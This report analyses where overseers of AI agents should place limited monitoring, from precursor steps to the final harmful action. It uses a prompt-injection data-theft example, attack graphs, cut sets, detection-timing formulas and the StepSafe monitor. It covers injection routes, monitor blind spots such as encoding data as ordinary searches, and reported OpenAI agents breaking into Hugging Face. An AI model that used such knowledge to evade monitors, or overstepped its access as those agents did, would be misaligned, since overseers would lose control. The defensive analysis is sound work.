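# Where to spend limited oversight of AI agents: early steps or the final harmful action

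## What early and late oversight of an AI agent mean

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, opening files or sending messages. An agent's mistake takes effect directly through its own actions, while a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. For this reason, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, argues for monitoring agents while they act.

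An AI agent usually needs several steps to cause serious harm, and its overseer has to decide which of them to check most closely. Early oversight focuses on the steps that make the harm possible, while late oversight focuses on the harmful action itself, just before it takes effect.

### Trajectories, monitors and the review budget

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly as a sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂, …, t_T, where each call names a tool and its arguments and moves the environment from one state to the next. The narrower record is enough to enforce rules about actions, but the fuller one also includes what the agent wrote between calls, which is often the only clue to why it made them.

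A monitor is a person, rule set or model that reads an agent's steps and raises an alarm or blocks an action. AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

Monitoring costs money even when a model does the reading. OpenAI put the extra computing for its new safety monitoring at about 20%, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Human attention is far scarcer. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, an earlier system covered tens of millions of trajectories from OpenAI's coding agents in five months and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one for every ten thousand trajectories. Reading just ten million trajectories at ten minutes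 each would have taken about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 2,000 people working full time for those five months.

More money would not entirely solve the problem. People deploy agents to avoid supervising each action, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that close monitoring defeats that purpose, while looser monitoring misses failures that become apparent only over many actions. Partnership on AI adds that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people meant to respond to it.

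The review budget is the number of checks, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or hours of human attention available for oversight in a given period. Developers stretch it by running checks that use few resources before checks that use more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), then a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. A gate is a low-resource first filter of this kind that decides which steps get a more intensive review. With a good gate, developers can briefly check nearly every step, but they still have to ration careful review.

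### A running example: the sales report

A company asks an agent to prepare its quarterly sales report and gives it access to a shared folder. Someone outside the company has put a file in that folder. The file looks like sales notes but also contains instructions to collect the customer records and send them to an outside address. The agent follows those instructions. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make the agent act for someone other than its user.

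| Step | What the agent does | Role | How the same step could be innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the file with the planted text | Precursor step | Reading sales files is the task |
| 2 | Finds a database credential in a settings file | Precursor step | Agents open settings files all the time when looking for data |
| 3 | Uses the credential to open the customer database | Precursor step | The report may need customer figures |
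| 4 | Sends the customer records to the outside address | Point of harm | Perhaps the address belongs to the company's accountant |

A precursor step does no serious harm itself but brings a harmful action within the agent's reach. Step 1 supplies the instruction and the address, step 2 the key, and step 3 the data. The point of harm is the action that does the harm, here sending the data. Opening a customer database without permission could reasonably count as a harm already, and for a hospital's records it might well be one. The point of harm would then be step 3. The owner of the data has to decide which step counts as the harm before "early" and "late" have a definite meaning.

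### The case for early oversight

An alarm at step 2 leaves two more steps in which to respond. With a fast agent, those steps may take only seconds, but some incidents unfold more slowly. After agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

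Early intervention can also stop several harms at once. The credential in the example lets the agent do anything in the database that its permissions allow, which could include deleting records, altering them or copying them into another system. A check on outgoing messages would catch none of these actions, but revoking the credential at step 2 prevents them all, along with uses that nobody has thought of.

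A reviewer who sees only the outgoing message learns that customer records were on their way to a strange address, but doesn't learn about the planted file, which stays in the folder where the next agent may read it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the more general point that many failures barely show in an agent's final output but are visible in its trajectory. It recommends automated alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, along with regular samples for experts to read.

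*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a working monitor based on the early view. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier translates it into a change in the run's "safety state", using fixed rules for 85% of steps and a language model for the other 15%. The monitor then looks up the probability that a run of this kind, in this state, will reach a violation within a set number of further steps, and intervenes if the probability exceeds a threshold. The paper reports that the whole check takes under 0.001 milliseconds, which can only be true of the steps that the fixed rules handle. Still, the forecast is fast enough that it could run on every step. Most of the dispute between early and late oversight is about whether such forecasts are good enough to act on.

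### The case for late oversight

As the last column of the table shows, steps 1 to 3 all have ordinary explanations, which are usually correct. By step 4, the recipient and the contents are both filled in, so a reviewer can check whether a sales report requires sending customer records to this address, rather than guess what the agent might do next.

Harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones in normal use, so a monitor that stops every agent that opens a settings file will mostly stop agents doing their jobs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between missed detections, which let harmful actions proceed, and false alarms, which erode users' trust and reduce the agent's autonomy. People who have dismissed many false alarms are also likely to dismiss a real one.

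Late oversight also requires less foresight. The agent might get the records without the credential, by finding an unsecured backup of the database, using a connection that another program left open, or asking a second agent for them. An overseer who watches settings files would miss all of these routes, but each still has to end with customer data leaving the company. This argument assumes that the overseer knows all the ways data can leave. It could go out in an email, a web request or a shared document, and an overseer who checks only one of these can miss the leak, just as one who watches only one early route can.

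Late oversight still happens before the harmful action is carried out. The OpenAI system that Tarre described reviewed sessions after they had ended, which helps with the next run but cannot recall a message that has been sent. Partnership on AI classes sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transfers and data deletion. *StepSafe* (2026), which scores monitors on their timing, gives no credit for prevention to an intervention after the last preventable action.

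### Where the early view comes from: the cyber kill chain

The preference for catching trouble early is older than AI agents. Its best-known statement comes from three computer security specialists at the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, in which finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing form a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole. Their concern was well-funded groups that try to break into the same organisations for years, and their complaint was that standard incident response starts only once the intruder is in. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

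1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code into a carrier, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the carrier reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, so that the attacker keeps access.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server, which gives the attacker live control.
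7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically stealing data.

The attacker has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", whether it comes at stage 3 or stage 7. The preference for early stages therefore rests on other claims in the paper. A defender who studies only what happens after exploitation has fewer clues, and the attacker can get around those by switching backdoors. Preventing the break-in also avoids damage that a later clean-up cannot reach, for instance on a laptop that has left the protected network.

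Their evidence is a case from March 2009. On March 3, Lockheed Martin's response team caught an email whose attachment exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A second email the next day used the same exploit and backdoor. A third, on March 23, exploited a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The defenders still stopped it on delivery because it came through the same intermediate internet address as the second email, disguised its contents with the same algorithm and carried the same backdoor. The case supports early detection, but it covers three attempts by one adversary, as told by the people who stopped them. Detection also depended on the attacker reusing tools, and an AI agent that comes across a credential while looking for sales figures may leave no such signature.

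Defenders who block an intrusion early, at delivery, never see the rest of it, so Hutchins and colleagues tell them to reconstruct what would have followed. Otherwise, the same backdoor may get past them next time by a different route. Similarly, in the sales example, if the agent is stopped at step 2, no one learns whether it would ever have sent anything. Early steps show how a harm begins, but only later steps show where it was heading, which weakens the evidence argument for early oversight.

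*Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, a 2014 Dark Reading article by Giora Engel, objected that defenders cannot directly influence the chain's first three stages, that the first six go by quickly, and that the seventh can last for months and contain thousands of small steps. Engel advised defenders to concentrate on stage 7 and look for slight changes in behaviour inside the network before the damage is done. This report treats those changes as precursor steps, so watching for them is early oversight even though they occur in the last stage of the chain.

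The more damaging criticism is that attacks need not follow the stages in order. Microsoft's guide to the model notes that attackers do not always follow every stage, and that the security industry responded with newer models such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques with similar stages but no fixed order. Paul Pols studied the question in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, named after a hacking group. In the summary of the resulting model, *The Unified Kill Chain*, Pols reports that the case studies disprove the assumption that attackers must go through every phase in order. An attacker who skips a phase also avoids the controls that guard it. Pols therefore expects that guarding the phases that occur often, or that an attack path requires, will work better than trying to stop attacks as early as possible.

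Cloppert, one of the chain's inventors, concedes some of this. In *Security Intelligence*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Cloppert describes a six-stage version and says the point is how far the attacker has got. The stages are not a linear flow, since some can run in parallel or change places. Cloppert also admits that reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from normal activity, which is the main complaint about precursor steps from those who favour late oversight.

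AI agents fit the chain awkwardly for a further reason. Malone's *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* quotes the FBI's Patrick Reidy saying that the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An agent is much more like an insider, because it starts with an account, tools and some trust. In the sales example, writing the planted text resembles weaponization, getting it into the folder is delivery, and the agent's reading of it is roughly exploitation. The attacker doesn't install anything or need a control channel. The remaining steps fit within stage 7 of the original scheme, whereas Cloppert's version puts the use of stolen credentials under command and control. The stage names are therefore a poor guide to how close an agent is to doing harm.

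### Watching a step, blocking it, and removing the ability to take it

Oversight of a step can mean three different things. Watching means that a monitor reads the step and may raise an alarm while the agent carries on. Blocking means that a monitor holds the step before it takes effect and can refuse it. Removing the ability means making the step impossible for the agent, for example by keeping credentials out of the shared folder or giving the agent no connection to outside addresses.

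Hutchins and colleagues separated these in a matrix of defences. Against exploitation, for example, detection software on the machine can notice the exploit, a memory protection feature can disrupt it once it starts, and a patch denies it altogether. AI developers make similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. When monika_j and Hobbhahn propose claims for testing a company's monitors, they deliberately leave out sandboxes and blocking, and ask whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor.

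These differences affect how to spend a limited oversight budget. Watching doesn't interrupt anyone, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the alarm before step 4. Blocking requires a decision while the agent waits. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, the monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state that would follow, and either allows the call or discards it and tells the agent why. That feedback helps an honest agent recover, and presumably also helps a misdirected one look for another way to do what was blocked. *SafetyDrift* also allows for milder interventions: a warning, a pause for human approval, or a safer alternative.

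Removing an ability from an agent takes some work to set up but then uses almost none of the review budget. It also works whether or not anyone would have recognised the danger. However, it limits honest runs too, because an agent without access to the customer database cannot put customer figures in the report.

A company can combine these freely. It might take the credential out of the folder, watch for agents that go looking for others, and block any outgoing message that contains customer records. It makes sense to start with removal, because nobody has to review the use of an ability the agent no longer has. But the agent must keep the access its work requires. If the sales report needs customer figures, the agent will have a legitimate way into the database, and someone still has to decide whether to focus careful review on its entry to the database or on what it sends out.

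## Mapping the routes to harm and finding the steps they share

To choose between checking the agent's entry to the database and checking what it sends out, an overseer needs to know which routes to the harm go through each step. Network security specialists map such routes with an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attacker can take and what each step makes possible.

The easiest way to map the routes to a harm is to work backwards. The analyst starts with the harm that the owner of the data has named and asks what must already be true for it to happen. They then ask the same about each answer, stopping when they reach something an outsider can do without the agent's help.

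### Working backwards from the leaked records

In the sales report example, the harm is that customer records reach an outside address. Suppose the agent can send them in two ways, by email or by web request. It first has to get the records from the customer database, which requires a credential stored in a settings file. The planted text also has to prompt the agent to take these steps. An outsider could put that text in the shared folder, in an email to the sales team, on a web page that the agent looks up, or in a customer support ticket.

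```
shared folder ---+
email received --+
web page --------+--> credential --> database --+--> email sent ---+--> records
support ticket --+                              +--> web request --+    outside
```

Four ways in and two ways out make eight routes to the harm. A cut set is a set of steps that includes at least one step from every known route. It is minimal if removing any step would leave a route uncovered. This map has four minimal cut sets: all four ways in, the credential alone, the database alone, and both ways out.

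An unsecured backup of the database would add a route that skips both the credential and the database. The credential alone would then no longer be a cut set, so the overseer would have to check the backup as well. The set of ways in and the set of ways out would each still be a cut set.

When a harm requires several conditions at once, a logical formula records the routes to it better than a drawing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses one for a scenario in which a dormant instruction sits in many agents until a trigger makes them all destroy data. No such case has been documented so far. Every route needs the same six conditions, including that the agents have the authority to act and that recovery fails afterwards. The attack must also reach many agents. It can either copy itself from agent to agent or combine a widely broadcast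 trigger with tampering before the model's release or poisoned memory after it.

The formula gives three kinds of cut set. A defender can remove any one of the six shared conditions, block both the broadcast and the copying, or block tampering, poisoning and copying together. Matsuoka adds that some cuts are much easier to enforce than others. An authorisation check outside the model can reliably remove an agent's authority, whereas finding a dormant instruction requires judging the purpose of a piece of text.

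### Placing sensors on an attack graph

Noel and Jajodia, in *Advanced Vulnerability Analysis and Intrusion Detection through Predictive Attack Graphs*, describe software that draws these graphs automatically. It scans a network for machines, vulnerable programs and the connections that firewalls allow, compares the results with a database of known exploits, and simulates an attacker working inwards. In their small example, the firewall lets outside traffic reach only the web server, so an ordinary scan from outside finds nothing wrong with the mail server. The graph shows a two-step route to the mail server through the web server, and shows that fixing one of the network's four vulnerabilities would close it.

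The software treats any ability an attacker gains as permanent. It therefore needs to record only which exploits enable which others, not every possible order of events, so the graph grows with the square of the number of machines instead of exponentially.

Companies can seldom fix everything, so Noel and Jajodia also use the graph to place sensors on the routes that remain. Their example has five links between parts of a network, and a sensor on a network device can watch the links whose traffic passes through it. The aim is to watch all five links with as few sensors as possible. This is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large networks, but repeatedly choosing the device that covers the most unwatched links works well. Three devices tie at first with three links each, and the tie goes to the one that covers a link no other device covers. A second device covers the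 remaining two links, so two sensors are enough.

A cut set requires only one good alarm on each route, but watching every link lets defenders connect successive alarms into a single attack and infer steps that a sensor missed. When defenders can't investigate every alarm at once, Noel and Jajodia give priority to those closest to the critical asset, which favours late steps. Their software also offers three options for closing routes altogether: fixing the first layer the attacker meets, fixing the last layer before the target, or making the smallest set of fixes that separates the attacker from the target.

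Similar tools for AI agents are starting to appear. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing attack-graph generator with rules for how agents connect and for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Because a map of agents goes out of date quickly, the graph in *Airlock* (2026) contains only what the agents are currently doing, plus one further step that their permissions allow. *Airlock* uses a minimum cut of that graph to find where to contain agents that may be compromised.

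### Which stages attacks on agents pass through

A map shows the possible routes, and past attacks give some idea of which ones people use. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) collected 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. They call prompts that work like malware "promptware" and divide attacks into seven stages. The stages resemble those of the 2011 kill chain, except that reconnaissance comes after entry, because the malicious prompt makes the model do it. The counts below come from their list of attacks.

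| Stage | What happens | Attacks that include it (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious text enters the material the model is reading | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and other openings | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory or stored documents for later sessions | 17 |
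| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, moves money or runs the attacker's code | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to stop them at later steps. They recommend limiting privilege escalation, preventing persistence and remote control, restricting spread, and reducing the damage the final action can do. The trend in their data partly supports this. None of the 3 attacks from 2023 persisted or spread, but of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026, 12 persisted and 8 spread.

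Most of the middle stages are optional. Only initial access and the final action occur in all 36 attacks, though privilege escalation occurs in nearly all. A defender who relied on preventing persistence would have missed 19 of them, and one who relied on preventing spread would have missed 25. The attack on the sales report agent needs no persistence, remote control or spread, so measures against those would not stop it. They would still matter if the planted text told the agent to copy that text into next quarter's sales notes.

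The counts are a rough guide at best. Many of the 36 are attacks that researchers built and published because they worked, which helps explain why every one ends in a harmful action. A stage can also contain many separate steps. Initial access, for example, came through web pages, emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and a ticket in a project tracker, so guarding that stage would mean checking them all.

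### Choosing where to check when only one check is possible

Overseers of AI agents have limited capacity for careful review. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied a similar shortage among US and allied forces trying to intercept drugs on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America. In their game, a smuggler chooses a route through a network and an inspector sets up a checkpoint on one link. If the smuggler crosses that link, the inspector detects them with a known probability specific to the link. Both sides choose at random, since a predictable inspector is easy to avoid.

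For an agent, let pₑ be the probability that a check on step e recognises an attack that takes that step. This is the monitor's recall at step e. Suppose the overseer can check one step per run and has picked a cut set. Let S be the sum of 1/pₑ over all the steps in it. If the overseer checks each step with a probability proportional to 1/pₑ, the chance of detecting an attack on any known route is at least 1/S. The proof takes only a few lines:

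- The overseer checks step e with probability 1/(S × pₑ). Over the whole cut set, these probabilities add up to S/S = 1, so the plan uses exactly one check.
- Whatever route the attack takes, it passes through some step e in the cut set. The chance that the overseer is checking that step and recognises the attack is 1/(S × pₑ) × pₑ = 1/S.
- The result is the same for every step, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one to another. Moving checks from one step to a second would push the chance of detection at the neglected step below 1/S.

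The best cut set is the one with the smallest S. No other plan can guarantee a higher chance of catching the attacker, even if it spreads checks over the whole map. Each step can be treated as a pipe with capacity 1/pₑ. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow through the network equals the smallest S. An attacker who chooses routes in proportion to that flow takes step e with probability at most 1/(S × pₑ), so a check on any step succeeds with probability at most 1/S. Computers can find such flows quickly, which is how Washburn and Wood solve the game even when there are too many routes to list.

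Other papers allow more checks. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues) proves that if checks never fail, spreading r of them evenly at random over the k steps of the smallest cut set catches the attacker with probability r/k, and that no plan does better. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) considers several imperfect detectors with overlapping coverage. Finding the best positions then becomes computationally hard, even against an attacker whose strategy is known, and the paper develops approximate methods for large networks. The map for the sales report is small enough to avoid this difficulty.

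The following figures for the sales report agent are invented, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| Where the overseer checks | Steps to cover | Recall at each step | S | Guaranteed chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Credential store | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Outbound channels | 2 | 0.9 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| Outbound channels, if there are five | 5 | 0.9 | 5.56 | 0.18 |

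The credential store here is the settings file. The database is also a single step, but the table omits it on the assumption that misuse is no easier to recognise there.

With two outbound channels, late checks are narrowly the best option. With a third, their guarantee would fall to 0.30 and the credential store would become the best place to check, even though a check there misses more than half of the attacks that pass through the store. Checking the entry points works poorly in both cases. Even a monitor that always recognised planted text would guarantee only 0.25, because the overseer would be looking at the wrong entry point three times out of four. Under the formula, the best place to check depends on how many steps the overseer has to cover and how recognisable the harm is at each, not on how early the steps come.

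Low recall at a single step can also weaken a good cut set. If recall were 0.9 for emails but 0.3 for web requests, perhaps because the agent can encode the records to look like an ordinary search, the guaranteed chance of detection across the two channels would drop from 0.45 to 0.225. Achieving 0.225 would require the overseer to use three-quarters of its checks on web requests. If it split the checks evenly, an attacker who knew about the weakness would use web requests and face only a 0.15 chance of detection.

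More oversight helps some cut sets more than others. An overseer who can check both outbound channels in every run reaches 0.9. A second check at the credential store may add little, because a reviewer who rereads an ambiguous step will often make the same mistake.

The guarantee is a minimum because it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how often the overseer checks each step. An attacker who doesn't know this may be less successful. But the game leaves out the downsides of false alarms, and it counts every detection as a success, even if it comes too late to act on.

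*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses another game, Cut-The-Rope, which favours late checks more strongly. The defender should again guard the smallest cut set, but if there is only one path, it should check at the point nearest the target. Intuitively, an early check cannot stop an attacker who has already passed it. This matters less to an overseer who sees each run from the beginning, unless the attack passed the entry points before the run began, as when an agent starts work with a poisoned memory from last week.

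### Removing a shared step: the Rule of Two

When every route depends on the same step, the overseer may be able to remove that step instead of checking it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule for agents that face prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
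- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Stealing data through prompt injection requires all three properties. Each property is therefore a cut set on its own, because removing it closes every route that depends on it. If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The sales report agent has all three properties: it reads a folder that outsiders can write to, it can get into the customer database, and it can send messages. The company could remove A by letting the agent read only files that trusted employees wrote. It could remove B by keeping the agent away from customer data, if the report doesn't need any. Or it could restrict C by letting the agent send messages only to approved recipients, unless a person has read the draft. This brings back human review, but only for messages to new recipients,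 which should be rare for a quarterly report.

An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that searches the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An attack graph like Noel and Jajodia's, which assumes that attackers keep every ability they gain, would show a route to data theft that does not exist in this case. For agents whose permissions change as they work, the map should also include the abilities they have lost.

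The rule has limits, several of which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions, and users may approve warnings without reading them. Human approval also works poorly for background tasks. Removing A depends on knowing which inputs are trustworthy, and an employee who pastes a customer's email into the sales notes can introduce planted text that appears to come from a trusted source.

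Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences for each stage of their kill chain and found that all those strong enough to prevent an attack outright significantly restrict what the agent can do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) therefore looks for the set of cuts that blocks every dangerous chain with the least disruption. The cheapest place to cut depends on what carries the malicious text:

- For configuration files with high authority, it is when someone writes to the file.
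- For ordinary working files, it is when a powerful model is about to read one that may contain planted text.
- For external material that the agent has to read, it is afterwards, by restricting the agent's riskier abilities.

The right place to intervene can therefore differ between routes to the same harm.

### Routes that are missing from the map

The guarantee of 1/S covers only the routes on the map. An overseer who spends every check on the credential store has a 0.40 chance of catching an attack that goes through it, but will miss any attack that uses a forgotten backup, even if recall at the store improves.

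No mapping method can be relied on to find every route to harm. Noel and Jajodia's graphs contain only known attack paths, because the software builds them from a database of known exploits. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a system of agents may contain infinitely many dangerous chains, and designers may be unable to list them all in advance. An agent can also find routes by itself, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

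Some cut sets still work when the map misses a route. An attack that uses the backup still has to send the records out, so checks on the outbound channels remain as good as before, provided that the map includes every channel. An overseer should therefore prefer a cut set whose steps it can list completely, even if checks on those steps have somewhat lower recall.

Entry points are the hardest to list, since almost anything an agent reads could contain planted text. Outbound channels are easier because the company can decide what they are. If the agent's network allows only the connections on a short approved list, that list contains all the channels, unless the software enforcing it has a flaw. A shorter list also makes the remaining checks more effective. In the invented figures, closing three of five outbound channels raises the guarantee from 0.18 to 0.45.

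## Finding the last step at which an alarm still helps

The 1/S guarantee counts every detection as a success, but an alarm prevents harm only if the response finishes before the harm occurs. The overseer therefore also needs to know how much time an alarm at each step would leave and how long the response would take.

### The critical detection point

Guards at nuclear sites face the same problem. Fences and locked doors only delay a determined intruder, so they work if the delay lasts until the guards arrive. The *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), advises governments to check this by comparing two timelines: how long the intruder needs for each task on the way to the target, and how long the site needs to detect the intruder, confirm that the alarm is real and get guards to the right place.

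The critical detection point is the last point on the path where a sensor can raise the alarm and still leave the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. Sensors beyond it add nothing to the chance of interruption. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the detection chances of the sensors up to that point, the chance of interruption is 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)…, which is the chance that at least one of them detects the intruder. The designer repeats the calculation for every path and judges the site by the path with the lowest chance.

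The handbook also notes that a delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. Making the sales report agent wait an hour before it opens the shared folder would not help, because no monitor would have had anything to detect yet. Making it wait an hour between opening the customer database and sending a message would give responders an extra hour to act on any earlier alarm.

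A response that arrives in time must also succeed. The IAEA multiplies the chance of interrupting an intruder by the chance that the guards then defeat them. For an agent, the equivalent is choosing a response that still works. If the agent has copied the records but not yet sent them, revoking its database credential is no use, but pausing the agent would work.

### EASI: adding up the chances of a timely alarm

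The time intruders and guards take varies, so a sensor near the critical detection point may or may not leave guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, handles this variation with probabilities. Sandia, the US weapons laboratory where Bennett worked, designed the method to run on a pocket calculator.

Sasser (1977), in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67*, sets out the formula. Let Dᵢ be the chance that an alarm at step i goes off and reaches the guards, and Tᵢ the chance that they then arrive in time. With three sensors, the chance of stopping the intruder is:

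D₁T₁ + (1 − D₁)D₂T₂ + (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)D₃T₃

Each term is the chance that the first alarm comes at that step, multiplied by T, the chance that it comes soon enough. EASI approximates T as e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ)), where μ is the average time remaining minus the average response time, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times. If the two times are equal on average, T is 0.5.

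Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through an example in which a saboteur crosses open ground in view of a camera, then forces two locked doors with alarms. The camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting the saboteur, and each door alarm has a 0.97 chance. An alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching the guards, who need about four minutes to respond.

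Despite two nearly perfect sensors, the chance of stopping the saboteur is only 0.35. The camera leaves the guards 7.6 minutes to respond and contributes 0.27 of that. The first door alarm leaves 3.6 minutes, which is slightly too short, and contributes 0.08. The second leaves six seconds and contributes practically nothing. Raising the camera's detection chance to 0.8 raises the total to 0.75. Halving the guards' response time instead raises it to 0.91, because the first door alarm then usually comes soon enough.

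The same sum works for an agent. In the sales example, suppose a monitor reads three of the agent's steps in every run and raises an alarm after each has taken effect. These figures are invented:

| Step | Chance of detection | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Chance of a timely response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the planted text | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Finds the credential | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.196 |
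| Sends the records | 0.9 | 0.378 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Total | | 0.958 | | 0.50 |

The monitor detects almost 96% of the attacks, but the company stops only 50% of them. Raising the first detector's chance of catching an attack from 30% to 50% increases the share stopped to 63%. Making the last detector perfect leaves that share at 50%, because nearly all of its alarms come too late.

Suppose the company holds each outgoing message until the monitor has checked it. The chance of a timely response at the last step becomes 1, and the total rises to 0.86. This is a minimum because EASI counts only the first alarm. If the response to an early alarm comes too late, the monitor can still catch the attack when it checks the held message. Counting these later catches raises the total to 0.95 if misses at different steps are independent. Improving the first detector from 0.3 to 0.5 would then add only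 about 0.01, compared with 0.13 when messages aren't held. The case for early oversight is therefore strongest where nobody can hold the final action.

EASI's assumptions suit guards and fences better than agents. It treats sensors as independent, but planted text that misleads a monitor at one step may well mislead it at the next. It also assumes that times follow a bell curve, but an agent might wait an hour for a program to finish and then take three steps in two seconds. An overseer should therefore measure the time remaining from real trajectories and pay attention to the fast ones.

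### StepSafe: training a monitor to intervene on time

Neither the IAEA's formula nor EASI penalises false alarms, so both always favour more sensitive early sensors. *StepSafe*, from researchers at Yale University and the data storage company NetApp, addresses this problem. The researchers trained a monitor to read each action before the agent carries it out and decide whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the agent.

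They gave each harmful trajectory in the training data three landmarks:

- **The first signal** is the first step at which the risk is visible from what has happened so far.
- **The boundary** is the step that breaks the rules the agent is supposed to follow.
- **The last preventable step** is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

They may all fall on the same step. The monitor's reward for each choice depends on where the agent is in relation to them:

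| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with the last preventable step still to come | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question is the best choice while an answer could still clear up the doubt, but it is no better than doing nothing once the harm is about to happen. The scheme gives the same penalty, −1, for stopping a harmless step as for letting a disaster through. A hospital would probably want to weigh the two errors differently. In one variation, the researchers raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25. False alarms fell from 20.0% of safe runs to 15.7%, but the share of harmful runs that the monitor failed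 to stop in time rose from 27.6% to 32.4%.

The researchers trained small open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, first on 2,402 example verdicts and then by reinforcement learning on 3,184 recorded trajectories containing 22,000 labelled steps. Most steps are harmless, so a monitor can score well by almost always letting the agent continue. A version trained on every step by simple imitation failed to stop 67% of harmful runs in time. The full method avoids this by giving harmless and harmful steps equal total weight, and by comparing each verdict only with other verdicts on the same step.

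The monitor also learns from its false alarms. It writes rules explaining why a recurring alarm was mistaken, and training keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar violations it is tested against.

The training set includes 512 specially written pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless trajectory. The two are identical up to the boundary, where they differ in a single detail, such as the recipient or a permission. In the sales example, one agent would send the customer records to a stranger and the other to the company's accountant. An alarm on any earlier step would stop both agents, so the monitor has to judge the action itself. The paper concludes that timely intervention matters more than early intervention.

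That conclusion partly reflects how the researchers built the pairs. They removed every clue before the boundary, so early alarms could only be wrong. The pairs are good practice in telling similar actions apart, but they don't show how often precursor steps in real attacks reveal the attack.

The researchers tested the monitor on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks: R-Judge, AgentHarm, ATBench, and the safety and security parts of ASSEBench. The table's last column gives Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

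| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped in time | Safe runs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% | 64.0 |
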